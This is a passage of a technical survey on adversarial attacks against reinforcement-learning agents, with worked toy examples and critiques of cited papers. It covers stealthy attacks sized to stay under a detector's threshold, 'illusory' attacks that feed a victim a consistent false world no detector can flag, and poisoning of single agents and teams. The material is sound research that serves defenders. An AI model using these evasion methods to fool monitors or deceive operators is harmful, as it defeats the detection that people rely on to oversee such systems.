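If the robot sends "forward" or "turn", it gets the smaller of the first two numbers, because the attacker chooses which of the two commands the wheels carry out. With one step left, the attacker gains nothing by luring the robot onto the ledge, so the robot can safely drive forward. With more steps left, the attacker would lure it there, so the robot crawls. Without a time limit, the robot crawls forever and earns 5, while the policy that is best without an attacker earns only 1.2 under attack.

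If the attacker has a different goal, the victim works out how the attacker would alter each command, then picks the command with the best result for itself. Either way, each step only requires comparing every command with every permitted replacement.

### A grid with two unmonitored regions

McMahan and colleagues tested attack and defence on a ten-by-ten grid. The victim starts in the top-left corner and has 20 steps to reach the bottom-right corner. It earns 1 when it arrives and 1 for each further step there, and it loses 20 whenever it enters a cell with lava. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best return is 3. The attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored regions, at the top right and the bottom left, and the victim's original route passes through the top-right one.

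| Attack | Victim's return |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| On the true state | 0 |
| On observations | −100 |
| On actions | −160 |

The observation attack tricks the victim into entering lava five times, and the action attack forces it in eight times. The state attack can place the victim directly in the lava, but the victim walks straight out again, so the attack only keeps it from the goal. The grid is so small that these results are exact for the best attack through each channel.

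The computed defence is a different route that passes between the two regions. The victim never enters a cell where the attacker can act, so it keeps the full 3 whichever channel the attacker uses. Observation attacks make the general problem hard, but they cause no difficulty here because the victim's readings are accurate along the whole route.

The result depends almost entirely on the victim knowing where attacks can occur, and on a convenient layout. The safe route is as short as the original one. A route two moves longer would have earned 1, and one four moves longer would not have reached the goal in time. If the regions had met in the middle, the victim would have had to cross one or give up the goal. If the operator had overlooked a third unmonitored region on the new route, the guarantee of 3 would no longer hold, and the defence has no fallback. Real operators may know which cameras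 or radio links are exposed, but a per-step budget ε usually applies everywhere, which leaves the victim no safe region.

### Perturbations that cannot change the best action

In all of these examples, the attacker can make a state look like one that calls for a different action. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that real perturbations seldom do this. A few altered pixels in Pong do not move the ball, and a player who saw the altered image clearly would make the same move. They therefore remove some readings from the perturbation set and keep only

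B*(s) = the readings in B(s) that have the same best action as s

where "best" refers to the ordinary MDP without an attacker. They call the result the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP. In it, the ordinary best policy is also the best policy under attack, from every state and without any randomising or memory. Robustness then costs nothing in normal operation.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the definition. The ordinary best policy takes the same action on every reading in B*(s), so the attacker cannot change its actions. For the track robot, B*(track) contains only "track" and B*(ledge) only "ledge", so the attack is no longer possible. In the three-state example, the attacker can still make the victim confuse S2 with S3, which does no harm, but can no longer disguise S1. The theorem is correct, but it excludes exactly the attacks that made the victim's problem difficult.

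The result therefore depends on how many states have readings that B* removes. Li and colleagues assume continuous states and a small ε, and show that these states lie within about ε of places where two actions are equally good or where the best action changes abruptly. They estimate that such states make up a share of order ε^d of a d-dimensional space, which would be negligible.

That estimate fits isolated points. If Q-values vary smoothly, however, the best action usually changes across a surface, such as the line that separates "pass on the left" from "pass on the right". The share of states within ε of a surface is of order ε. In a square of side 1 with such a line down the middle, 2% of the states lie within ε = 0.01 of the line, whereas ε² is 0.01%.

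With more dimensions, an attacker may be able to change the best action in a larger share of states. Suppose a state has 100 coordinates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best action depends on whether their sum exceeds 50. An attacker who can shift every coordinate by 0.01 can shift the sum by 1, which is enough to change the best action in about 27% of states. Shifts of 0.05 are enough in about 92%.

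The victim can also spend a large share of its time in a small share of the state space. An agent that balances a pole pushes left or right depending on which way the pole leans, so a good policy keeps the pole close to the point where the best action changes. And an attacker needs only a few vulnerable states if one wrong action leads to a crash.

The assumption seems reasonable for small pixel changes in video games, but much less so for sensors that measure position, speed or angle. Even where it holds, trained networks fail, although they aim at the ordinary best policy. Li and colleagues attribute this to standard training methods, which reduce the average error in Q. A network can have a tiny average error and still choose wrongly in many narrow regions of states. If no two neighbouring regions are more than 2ε apart, every state has a harmful reading within ε. Only a limit on the largest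 error rules this out.

They therefore trained DQN agents to reduce an approximation of the largest error. On four Atari games, with five training runs each, the agents' scores under attack stayed close to their scores without one. The attack was projected gradient descent with ten small steps per image. It disturbs each decision separately and does not plan ahead, so an attacker that plans might still find the few frames in which a wrong move would greatly lower the score.

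## 2021 to 2026: attacks limited by detection, and attacks the victim knows about

An attack that stays within its per-step budget can still be detectable over many readings. Suppose a sensor measures the track robot's position with random errors whose standard deviation is 1 cm, and the attacker adds 0.14 cm to every reading. Nobody could spot this in a single reading. But the average of 690 readings has a standard error of only 0.04 cm, so the 0.14 cm shift becomes detectable.

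Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, argue that a size limit does not make an attack stealthy, because whether it is noticed depends on the victim's detector, and even a small change may violate the rules by which one state follows another.

### Measuring detectability

A detection budget usually limits the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between attacked and normal trajectories. If P(x) is the probability of trajectory x under attack and Q(x) its normal probability, the divergence is

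D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only if the attacked and normal trajectories have the same probabilities.

The link to detection time comes from the likelihood-ratio test. An ideal detector, which knows P and Q, adds up the logarithm of P/Q for each new observation. Under attack, this sum rises on average by the divergence per step. If the detector sounds the alarm when the ratio reaches 1,000, the probability that it ever does so without an attack is at most 1 in 1,000. At 0.01 nats per step, the divergence of the shifted position sensor, it needs about

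ln(1,000) / 0.01 = 6.9 / 0.01 ≈ 690 steps

A real detector needs longer because it has to estimate what the attack looks like. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) uses the divergence because it is easier to optimise than the detector's error rates, but warns that the divergence may measure stealth poorly over short runs.

If the attack can begin at any time, the standard detection method is CUSUM, which adds up the same evidence but restarts from zero whenever the sum turns negative. It will eventually raise a false alarm, so its operator chooses the average time γ_F between false alarms. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an attacker who knows γ_F. With γ_F = 1,000 steps, their formulas give a detection delay of about 170 steps for the shifted sensor. The usual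 approximation, ln(γ_F)/D, gives 690 because it assumes that detecting the change takes much less time than γ_F.

They measure damage as the size of the shift multiplied by the time until detection. A small shift lasts longer but does less harm per step. When the average time between false alarms, γ_F, is 1,000 steps, the best shift by their formulas is about 0.10 standard deviations, which lasts about 230 steps. The maximum damage grows with the square root of γ_F, so making false alarms 100 times rarer lets the attacker do ten times as much damage. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) extends the analysis to discrete time. It proves that an attacker who keeps the divergence near 1/γ_F can go unnoticed for about as long as the detector normally runs between false alarms.

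### The most damage at a given detectability

Russo and Proutiere apply this measure to an attacker who changes the victim's actions. The victim sees the true states but not which action reached the environment, and it computes its reward from the action it intended, so the reward provides no warning. Their information rate I is the average divergence per step between the next state's distribution under attack and its normal distribution. The attacker solves

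maximise damage subject to I ≤ b

where b is the detection budget.

Such an attacker needs some natural randomness to avoid detection. Suppose the track is slippery, and the robot slides onto the ledge on 1% of the steps on which it drives forward. The attacker replaces "forward" with "turn" on another 1.7%. Each attack looks like an ordinary slide, and the divergence is 0.01 nats per step on the track. Over 690 such steps, the robot ends up on the ledge about 19 times instead of 7. On the original dry track, a single such move would reveal the attack.

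The exact problem is hard to solve, so Russo and Proutiere replace I with an upper bound, which averages the divergences of the individual substitutions. The bound can be far too high. For the slippery track it is 0.079 nats, eight times the true rate, because it is calculated as if the detector were given the step to examine for each substituted turn. An attacker who kept the bound below 0.01 nats could replace only 0.2% of the commands.

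With this bound, the problem becomes a constrained MDP, whose optimal policy is generally randomized, as with expected budgets on the number of attacks. If detectability instead carries a fixed penalty, the attack's information rate again jumps as the penalty changes. In Russo and Proutiere's test on inventory control, where a store orders goods under uncertain demand, the deterministic attack had an information rate of either about 0.56 or 0.

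The same test compared the random attack with one that could change each order by at most three units. The two did similar damage, but the random attack took about three times as long to detect. Its budget was 0.21 nats per step, so an ideal detector at the 1-in-1,000 level might still need only 33 steps to detect it.

An operator can also use the method to compute the least detectable attack that causes a given loss. Repeating this for several policies shows which one makes such a loss easiest to notice. The operator needs to record state transitions to detect these attacks, because checking only the size of each change would miss the pattern.

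### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, set a similar budget for observation attacks. Their attacker solves

minimise the victim's expected return subject to D(Q‖P) ≤ b

where Q and P now describe the victim's whole record of observations and actions, so b covers the full run. As with any victim that remembers its observations, the attack MDP must include that record.

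The order of Q and P matters because a budget on D(Q‖P) alone can permit rare but obvious attacks. Suppose the attacker perturbs the dry-track robot in only 1% of runs, but so crudely that the first false reading proves the attack. The normal trajectory still has a probability of 99%, so D(Q‖P) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. D(P‖Q), the order Russo and Proutiere use, is infinite because some attacked trajectories never occur without an attack.

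If b is zero, the attack is "perfect", and no detector that sees only this record can do better than guessing. The one-step example of Franzmeyer and colleagues has two starting states, with probabilities of one third and two thirds. An unrestricted attacker always shows the victim the wrong state, which lowers the victim's expected return from 1 to 0 but swaps the frequencies of the two readings. An observer would need about 30 runs to detect the swap at the 1-in-1,000 significance level. The perfect attacker always lies when the rarer state occurs and lies half the time when the other does. Each reading then occurs as often as it would without an attack, and the victim's expected return is 1/6.

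The same trick works over many steps if the attacker simulates a consistent false world. Suppose the track robot starts on the track or the ledge with equal probability. The attacker shows it the wrong start, then the readings that the robot's actions would have produced from there. A robot on the track sees "ledge", turns, sees "track" and drives off the ledge. A robot on the ledge sees "track" and drives off at once. The average return falls from 9.5 to 0.6, although every sequence of readings is as common as it would be without the attack.

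Franzmeyer and colleagues built their perfect attacks this way for four control tasks, using a mirror image of the true starting state. They also trained illusory attackers by reinforcement learning, with a penalty on detectability that rises whenever the attacker exceeds its budget. The victim's detector was trained on normal runs and used a CUSUM rule tuned to flag about 3% of them. The table gives the victim's reward, with the share of runs flagged in brackets. The first two attacks each had a per-step budget of 0.2, while the perfect attack had no per-step limit.

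| Task | No attack | No detection budget | Illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

Avoiding detection barely reduced the damage the attacker did on CartPole but reduced it considerably on HalfCheetah. The perfect attacks did less damage than the trained ones on three of the four tasks, probably because they followed a fixed procedure and were not optimised.

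The detector flagged 0% of the attacked HalfCheetah runs but raises a false alarm on about 3% of normal runs, so an operator with many runs could notice that the false alarms had stopped. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the attacks with a penalty on the distance between each false reading and the one that the environment's dynamics predict from the previous false reading, rather than controlling the divergence itself. They then adjusted the limit to the detector's sensitivity, so the low detection rates describe stealth against this detector.

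Ten people also watched short videos of CartPole and Pendulum and marked the ones that looked wrong. They marked 34.2% of the normal videos, 32.4% of those with an illusory attack, and 81.4% of those with an attack with no detection budget. Because there were so few participants and some videos were only ten frames long, the study cannot show that people would miss an illusory attack during real operation.

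A second detector of a different kind may catch an attack that the first one misses. In *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), attacks designed to evade a detector based on a physical model of the system triggered no more alarms than normal operation, but a detector that used TimesFM, a general forecasting model, caught them. A second detector cannot catch a perfect illusory attack, though, if it reads the same falsified data. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the sensors and their connections as well as improving the detectors.

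*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two conditions an attacker may have to meet. Each false image should be one that could follow the images the victim has already seen. If the victim also has some independent knowledge of the true state, the false images must stay close to the true ones over the last few steps. An attacker who simulates a false world meets the first condition but usually not the second, so even a crude independent sensor can help the victim.

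### An attacker who has to learn the environment

A perfect simulation requires perfect knowledge of the environment. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who listens to the traffic between victim and environment and estimates the transition probabilities. The attacker then cuts the connection, sends the victim simulated states and steers the real system towards disaster.

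The victim has no model of the environment either, only a learned table of Q-values. It can still test whether its experience fits the table. For every state and action, it averages the temporal-difference errors

Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′)

over all its visits. If no Q-value is wrong by more than e, each average eventually stays within (1 + γ)e of zero in the real environment. A false transition model shifts the average by an amount that depends on how much the false next states change the expected reward and future value. Let Φ be the smallest such shift over all states and actions. Under attack, the average eventually differs from zero by at least Φ − (1 + γ)e. The two ranges do not overlap if

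Φ > 2(1 + γ)e

Rani and Franceschetti call this the information-advantage condition. If it holds, an alarm threshold of (1 + γ)e will, with near certainty, eventually catch the attack without raising false alarms.

The condition can require very accurate Q-values. If the attacker's simulation of the slippery track makes the robot slide on 3% of steps instead of 1%, the average for driving forward shifts by only 0.018, because the ledge is worth only about 1 less than the track. For the condition to hold there, the robot's Q-values, which are around 10, would have to be accurate to within 0.005. A detector that counted slides would find this error much more easily.

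Φ is the smallest shift, so it is zero if the attacker has learned even one state and action exactly. This could easily happen with the robot, because nothing on the ledge is random. The guarantee then no longer applies, but the detector may still succeed because it raises the alarm for the largest deviation it finds.

An attacker who intervenes only part of the time is harder to catch. If it attacks a fraction ν of the time, the condition becomes

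νΦ > 2(1 + γ)e

An attacker that acts on one step in ten therefore forces the victim to cut its error to a tenth. Errors in learned Q-values shrink roughly with the square root of training time, so this takes about 100 times as much training. The attacker also does less damage per step.

Both sides improve at the same rate, and the training time the victim needs grows in proportion to the time the attacker has spent listening. The constant of proportionality includes the factor (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 at γ = 0.4 and 3,610 at γ = 0.9. Rani and Franceschetti used γ = 0.4 for their simulation, a random walk over 11 positions. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of training times, and a straight line separated the combinations in which the victim usually detected the attack from those in which it usually didn't.

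They also state that no detection algorithm can improve on this proportional growth. Their proof assumes the information-advantage condition, which is specific to their own detector, so it does not rule out a better detector. The guarantees also do not limit the damage the attacker does before the averages settle.

### A victim who knows the strategy

Some victims know how they are being attacked. If the attacker always swaps the robot's two readings and the robot knows this, it can swap them back and earn the full 10. Lu, Lai and Xu make the same objection to poisoning attacks that always turn a given environment into the same false one. Their paper *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* proposes a random deception that the victim cannot undo even if it knows every probability the attacker uses.

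The true transition probabilities X come from a finite list, and the attacker and the victim both know how likely each entry is. Before training starts, the attacker draws false transition probabilities Y from a distribution P(Y | X) that it chose in advance. The victim trains in Y, and both X and Y stay fixed throughout training. The victim then works out how likely each possible X is given Y, picks the policy with the lowest expected regret and acts in X.

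The attacker wants Y to tell the victim as little as possible about X. The measure is the mutual information,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the victim's uncertainty about X before training and H(X | Y) its average uncertainty afterwards. Two equally likely possibilities have an uncertainty of 1 bit. If C(X → Y) is the cost of making X look like Y, the attacker's problem is

minimise I(X; Y) subject to E[C(X → Y)] ≤ B

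Rate-distortion theory has the same form. It studies how few bits can describe a signal within a permitted average error. Here the average cost of the deception replaces that error.

### From lost information to lost reward

The lower bound on the victim's regret follows in three steps.

1. Suppose each X has a different best policy, and any other policy loses more than g in at least one starting state. The victim's choice of policy then amounts to a guess about X. If P_e is the smallest possible probability of guessing wrong, the expected regret is at least g · P_e.
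2. Given Y, one can describe X by stating whether the best guess is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other n − 1 possibilities is true. The first part takes at most h(P_e) bits on average, where h(p) is the uncertainty of an event with probability p. The second takes at most log₂(n − 1) bits and is necessary only a fraction P_e of the time. This gives Fano's inequality:

   h(P_e) + P_e log₂(n − 1) ≥ H(X | Y)

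3. H(X | Y) equals H(X) − I(X; Y). Less information therefore means a higher minimum for P_e and so for the regret.

For two equally likely environments and no information, the inequality becomes h(P_e) ≥ 1, so P_e is one half and the regret is at least g/2. Lu and colleagues use log₂ n instead of log₂(n − 1), which guarantees only P_e ≥ 0.23 in this case. They also give a simpler version,

P_e ≥ [H(X | Y) − 1] / log₂ n

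which guarantees nothing for two equally likely environments, because the right-hand side is then at most zero. Their main numerical example has exactly two.

This is the example from the discussion of expected budgets, where the regret peaks at about 44.3% of the norm of the unattacked value, at a budget of 0.711. Making X₁ look like X₂ uses 1.5 units of budget, and the reverse uses 2. An attacker that minimises mutual information instead of maximising regret directly needs a budget of 0.7285 to reach the same peak.

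Removing all the information would take a budget of at least 0.75. The regret can peak at a smaller budget because the victim only has to choose a policy. Once both possible training results lead it to choose the same policy, the remaining information is useless.

### How far "invincible" goes

A deception can be irreversible without randomness. In the same example, the attacker could always show X₂. It would then lie only when X₁ is real, which happens half the time and costs 1.5, so the average cost would be 0.75. The victim would learn nothing about which environment is real. Choosing between X₁ and X₂ by coin toss hides the same information at a higher average cost of 0.875. The victim can reverse a fixed deception only if each true environment leads to a different false one. Randomness becomes useful when the attacker's budget is too small to hide the truth completely.

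The proof also requires that Y be the victim's only evidence about X. If the victim has further evidence Z, the relevant quantity is I(X; Y, Z), which can be large even when I(X; Y) is zero. Trusted rewards, recognisable states and experience after deployment could each provide such evidence.

A victim that could trust its rewards could defeat one of the paper's attacks. Lu and colleagues suggest randomly relabelling the states during training, which disguises the transition probabilities without the attacker having to know them. In their test, the rewards stay genuine and range from 1.0 to 1.3 in the first state, from 2.0 to 2.3 in the second and from 3.0 to 3.3 in the third. If the victim knew these values, it could identify each state from a single reward and undo the relabelling.

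Illusory attacks depend on a similar assumption. Franzmeyer and colleagues suppose that the victim sees no independent reward during operation. Without trustworthy readings or rewards, the robot that starts on the track or the ledge with equal probability can guarantee only 6 on average, as before. With genuine rewards, it can turn once and work out where it started by whether it earns 1.2 or 0. It can then keep track of its own position and ignore the sensor, averaging 9.15, close to the 9.5 it averages when not attacked.

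*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) notes that no bandit learner can by itself withstand unlimited falsification of rewards. Checking the true reward in every round removes the effect of the attack, but true rewards may be hard to obtain, so the paper studies how few checks are enough.

Recognisable states help the victim detect an attack in the same way as rewards. In one test by Lu and colleagues, the attacker shifts each CartPole reading by a fixed amount during training, with a shift of 0.3 radians for the pole's angle. The standard task ends when the pole leans more than about 0.21 radians. A victim who knows this rule and sees a larger angle while the task continues can infer that the readings are shifted.

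The assumption that the victim stops learning after training may matter most. Suppose the robot's two command wires are crossed in half of all cases, and the attacker has ensured that training doesn't reveal whether they are. After training, the robot starts on the track and always sees its true state. The best deterministic policy that ignores experience always sends the same command. It earns 10 with one wiring and 6.3 with the other, which is on average 1.8 less than a robot that knows its wiring would earn. A robot that keeps learning can send "forward" once and, if it ends up on the ledge, infer that the wires are crossed and correct for this. Its average loss is only 0.35.

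Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023), in *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, rely on the same possibility. They let agents share knowledge about their environments, so that a poisoned agent can quickly identify the conditions it now faces and adjust its policy. In their experiments, this restored much of the performance lost to the poisoning.

Learning after deployment works only if the victim survives its first mistakes. If the robot with unknown wiring starts on the ledge, either command sends it over the edge in half the cases, and it learns the wiring too late to avoid the fall.

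## 2020 to 2026: one attacker and many victims

A warehouse may run dozens of robots on one network, and an attacker who controls that network can perturb all of them. The attacker has to decide which robots to attack, as well as when and how.

### Several victims as one

For a central attacker, n victims are mathematically one victim. Let sᵢ be the state of victim i, and let the joint state be the list s = (s₁, …, sₙ). The attacker shows each victim a reading ŝᵢ, each victim picks an action aᵢ by its own fixed policy πᵢ, and the environment moves to the next joint state. Summing over the actions the victims might take gives the transition probabilities of the attack MDP:

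P̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π₁(a₁ | ŝ₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | ŝₙ) × P(s′ | s, a)

This is the formula for a single victim with lists in place of single states, readings and actions. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victims' total reward. The results for one fixed victim therefore also hold here, including that some best attack is deterministic and uses the same rule at every step. The same substitution works in the meta-MDP, which covers all four channels.

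The attacker's problem becomes harder to solve as the number of robots grows. The track robot has three states, counting "end", so two robots have nine joint states and ten robots have 3¹⁰ = 59,049. With ten robots, the attacker has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of readings to choose from in each joint state. A budget of 20 attacks raises the number of states to about 1.24 million, because the attacker's state must also include how many attacks are left.

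If the victims don't affect one another and the attacker has no budget shared across them, the value of a joint state is the sum of the victims' separate values, so the attacker can solve ten small problems instead of one large one. If the victims are independent and identical, the attacker only needs to know how many are in each state, and there are only 66 ways to distribute ten robots over three states. The full joint state matters when the victims differ and also share an environment, a reward or the attacker's budget.

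### Two robots on the track

Suppose two robots drive on separate tracks, each earning a reward of 10 without an attack, and the attacker has one budget for both. One false reading reduces a robot's reward by 0.7, and two in a row reduce it by 8.8.

| Attacks in total | Best division | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2 and 0 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 17.6 |

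An attacker who split two attacks evenly would do only 1.4 damage, because both robots would turn back from the ledge.

If the attacker can fool only one robot per step, the order of its attacks also matters. With four attacks, it should use two on one robot, then two on the other. The first robot loses 8.8. The second loses the same amount two steps later, or 0.9² × 8.8 = 7.1 after discounting, so the total loss is 15.9. If the attacker alternated between the robots, each would return to the track before its next false reading, and the total loss would be only 2.4.

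On the slippery track, where 1% of forward moves end on the ledge, the best plan for an attacker with a single attack is to wait until any robot slides onto the ledge and then make it fall, rather than choose a target in advance. Against one robot, this does about 0.74 damage, because the slide usually comes late or not at all in the time that counts. With ten robots, the chance that at least one slides is almost 10% per step, and the same single attack does about 4.1 damage. The attacker has to watch all ten robots to get this benefit.

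### Attackers with separate budgets

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems*, consider m attackers and n victims. Attacker j has its own budget bⱼ and pays a cost D(i, j) to attack victim i, which differs from pair to pair. The victims follow the policy that is best without an attack and don't know they are under attack.

Each time step has two halves. In the first half the attackers change what the victims perceive, and in the second the victims act on their perceptions and move. The planning state is

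σ = (true states, perceived states, remaining budgets)

If the budgets have to last the whole game, an attack consists of a false state for each victim and a table of zeros and ones that records which attackers take part in attacking which victims. Lu and colleagues find the best attack by dynamic programming, here backward induction with two calculations per step:

V_{t+½}(σ) = Σ P(σ′ | σ, a*) [R(σ, σ′) + V_{t+1}(σ′)]

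V_t(σ) = min over affordable attacks of Σ P′(σ″ | σ, attack) V_{t+½}(σ″)

The first line covers the victims' move, where a* contains the actions they choose based on their perceived states and R is their total reward. The second line covers the attack, which changes the perceptions and reduces the budgets.

The test had two attackers, two victims, three locations on a circle and five time steps. A victim could go left, go right or stay, and its move succeeded 80% of the time. Each attacker had a budget of 10 units for the whole game. Attacker 1 used 3 units to attack one victim and 2 to attack the other, while attacker 2 used 1 unit to attack either. The best attack reduced the victims' reward to 51% of what they earned without attacks, and random attacks reduced it to about 84%.

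These budgets were generous, since Attacker 2 alone could attack both victims at all five steps for exactly 10 units. Unless a second attacker makes a deception more likely to succeed, the budgets did not limit the attack, and the victims would have kept the same 51% against an attacker with an unlimited budget.

Lu and colleagues also study budgets that refill at every step, like a battery that recharges but can hold only so much. Nothing carries over, so the planning state no longer needs the remaining budgets. Instead, each step contains an allocation problem. If xᵢⱼ is the amount that attacker j spends on victim i, the attackers solve

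minimise Σₖ P(σₖ | x) V_{t+½}(σₖ) subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ bⱼ for every attacker j

where the sum in the objective runs over all combinations of perceptions the victims might end up with. Dynamic programming supplies the values V, and the allocation problem then determines the best spending for the current step.

Ranking the victims by damage per unit of budget isn't enough, because they will also have to share the next step's budget. If two robots are on the ledge and the attacker can fool only one per step, the other gets away. Having both there is therefore worth less to the attacker than the sum of their separate values.

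In the test, the probability of fooling victim i was

pᵢ = min(Σⱼ xᵢⱼ / Cᵢⱼ, 1)

where Cᵢⱼ is the cube of the distance between attacker and victim plus 0.0001. The paper prints max instead of min. That would make every deception certain even if the attackers spent nothing, and it contradicts the surrounding text, in which the probability rises with spending until it reaches 1.

With budgets of 0.8 and 0.5 per step, the victims kept 28% of their unattacked reward, compared with about 54% under a random allocation. These budgets seldom limited the attackers either. Each attacker stayed at one location, where it could fool a victim using almost none of its budget. The budgets were too small only when both victims were at the third location, where the attackers could fool an average of 1.3 victims per step. In every other arrangement, they could fool both with certainty. The budget needed for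 an attack and the rules for success differed between the two tests, so the lower figure doesn't show that refilling budgets are more dangerous than budgets for the whole game.

### Is a single attacker realistic?

Lu and colleagues object that earlier work usually assumes a single attacker who has unlimited resources and finds every victim equally hard to attack. They expect real attacks to come from several attackers with limited resources. Their point about victims is convincing, since a nearby robot may be much easier to jam than a distant one.

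But their own attackers have separate budgets and a single planner. One program observes every true state and every remaining budget, and it chooses all the attacks together.

Pooling several attackers' budgets under a single attacker can strengthen the best attack but never weaken it. Any plan that keeps each attacker within its own budget uses at most b₁ + … + bₘ in total. A single attacker with that total budget could carry out the same plan, provided it has the same means of attack and each uses the same amount of budget. Separate attackers can't always carry out the single attacker's plan. For example, suppose two attackers have one attack each, and one can reach only the first robot and the other only the second. Together they do 1.4 damage, while a single attacker with both attacks and access to both robots does 8.8.

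The damage from the pooled attacker is therefore an upper bound on what the separate attackers can do, though this example shows that the bound can be loose. It also takes less computation, because two separate budgets of 10 units have 121 combinations of remaining amounts, while a pooled budget of 20 has only 21 possible amounts. Attackers who can't communicate do no more damage than attackers with a common plan, because a central planner could copy their actions. In *CAMA*, Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026) criticise the field's focus on single adversaries and study malicious agents that collude, but these agents are also equivalent to one attacker if they collude perfectly.

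### One disguise for every victim

A central attacker may be unable to show each victim something different. In *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the attackers change the appearance of an object or of themselves, and every victim sees the same change. An attacker can do this without access to any victim's sensors.

Suppose one track robot is on the track and the other on the ledge. No single reading harms both, because "ledge" lures the first robot but sends the second back to safety, while "track" makes the second fall but keeps the first driving. The attacker's best plan is to show "track" now and lure the first robot from the next step on. The robots then keep 2.08 of their combined 19, compared with 1.2 if the attacker could show each a different reading.

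For a single time step, the paper bounds what the attacker loses by using one disguise. Let the attacker show everyone the disguise that is worst for victim j. Victim i then earns at most Cᵢⱼ more than under the disguise that would be worst for i. The attacker can choose j, so the victims' total reward is higher than under separate false readings by at most

min over j of Σ Cᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all victims except j. The bound is small if the same disguise hurts everyone. It doesn't cover a whole run, in which a different disguise may lead the victims to different states.

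The table shows the share of unattacked reward that the victims kept after five steps.

| Setting | Separate false readings | One disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Circle of three locations, 2 victims | 33.1% | 34.4% |
| 2 × 2 board, 2 victims | 43.6% | 47.3% |
| 3 × 3 board, 3 victims | 16.7% | 39.0% |

The two kinds of attack performed similarly in the two smaller settings, but on the larger board the victims kept more than twice as much reward under a shared disguise as under the other kind. The paper nevertheless concludes that the two kinds perform similarly.

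Another test on the larger board gave two attackers a shared budget that refilled at every step. Appearing to be on another square used one unit for each row and column of distance. The victims' reward fell as the budget rose to 6 units, at which point the attack did as much damage as it did with no budget limit. This was guaranteed, because the two disguises that use the most budget on that board take about 5 units together. The success formula again has max where it should have min.

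### Corrupting one member of a team

Members of a team, unlike the two separate robots, share a task and a reward, so the failure of one can ruin the work of all. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) describe *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as the first study of attacks on cooperative teams. They attacked a team of five StarCraft II units, two Stalkers and three Zealots. The units had been trained together on the team's total reward, using a method called QMIX, but each acted on its own observations.

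The attacker altered what one Stalker observed. Treating the other four units as part of the environment, it used reinforcement learning to find which of the Stalker's actions would reduce the team's reward most. It then used a gradient search to look for a false observation that would trigger the chosen action. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0% and its reward from 20 to 9.4. The changes to the Stalker's 96 inputs, each between −1 and 1, added up to 8.3 on average.

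The researchers also took direct control of the Stalker to compare different ways of choosing its actions.

| How the Stalker acted | Team's reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Its own policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest Q-value | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned attack | 9.39 | 0% |

The team already lost almost every game when the Stalker acted at random, so the fall to 0% mostly reflects how much this team needs all five members, and planning added only a little. Under the lowest-Q attack, the Stalker walked away and hid until its team had lost. Under the learned attack, it hid until the team was nearly beaten and then walked towards the enemy.

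An attack that chooses a target action first may then find no perturbation that triggers it. When the gradient search could take only small steps, the team still won 83% of its games against the learned attack, but only 2% against the lowest-Q attack. The learned attack chose more harmful actions but often failed to trigger them. A planner that solves the attack MDP avoids this problem because it chooses among readings whose resulting actions are known. Lin and colleagues penalised target actions that the victim rated far below its preferred one. This helped with larger perturbations, but with small steps the team still won 81% of its games.

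On the same map, again with one Stalker as the victim, the attack from *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* lowered the team's reward more than an attack designed specifically for teams did.

Teammates can sometimes make up for a corrupted member. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this makes attacks on a single agent easy to adapt to. Their attacker strikes one agent and then the agents that come to its aid. Training teams against this attack made them considerably more robust.

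In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), the attacker jointly chooses target actions for all compromised agents, assuming that their teammates will respond in the way that most hinders the attack. A limit on the size of the responses keeps this assumption from being too extreme. The attacker then searches for observations that make the compromised agents take the target actions. This is a cautious way to plan against policies that are already trained, because an attacker who knew the teammates' policies could predict their actual responses instead of assuming the worst.

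### Choosing whom to attack

Lin and colleagues fixed the victim in advance. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove that choosing the best victims in a large team is NP-hard. An attacker that can take over 8 of 64 agents has about 4.4 billion groups to choose from, and to compare them exactly it would have to work out the best attack with each.

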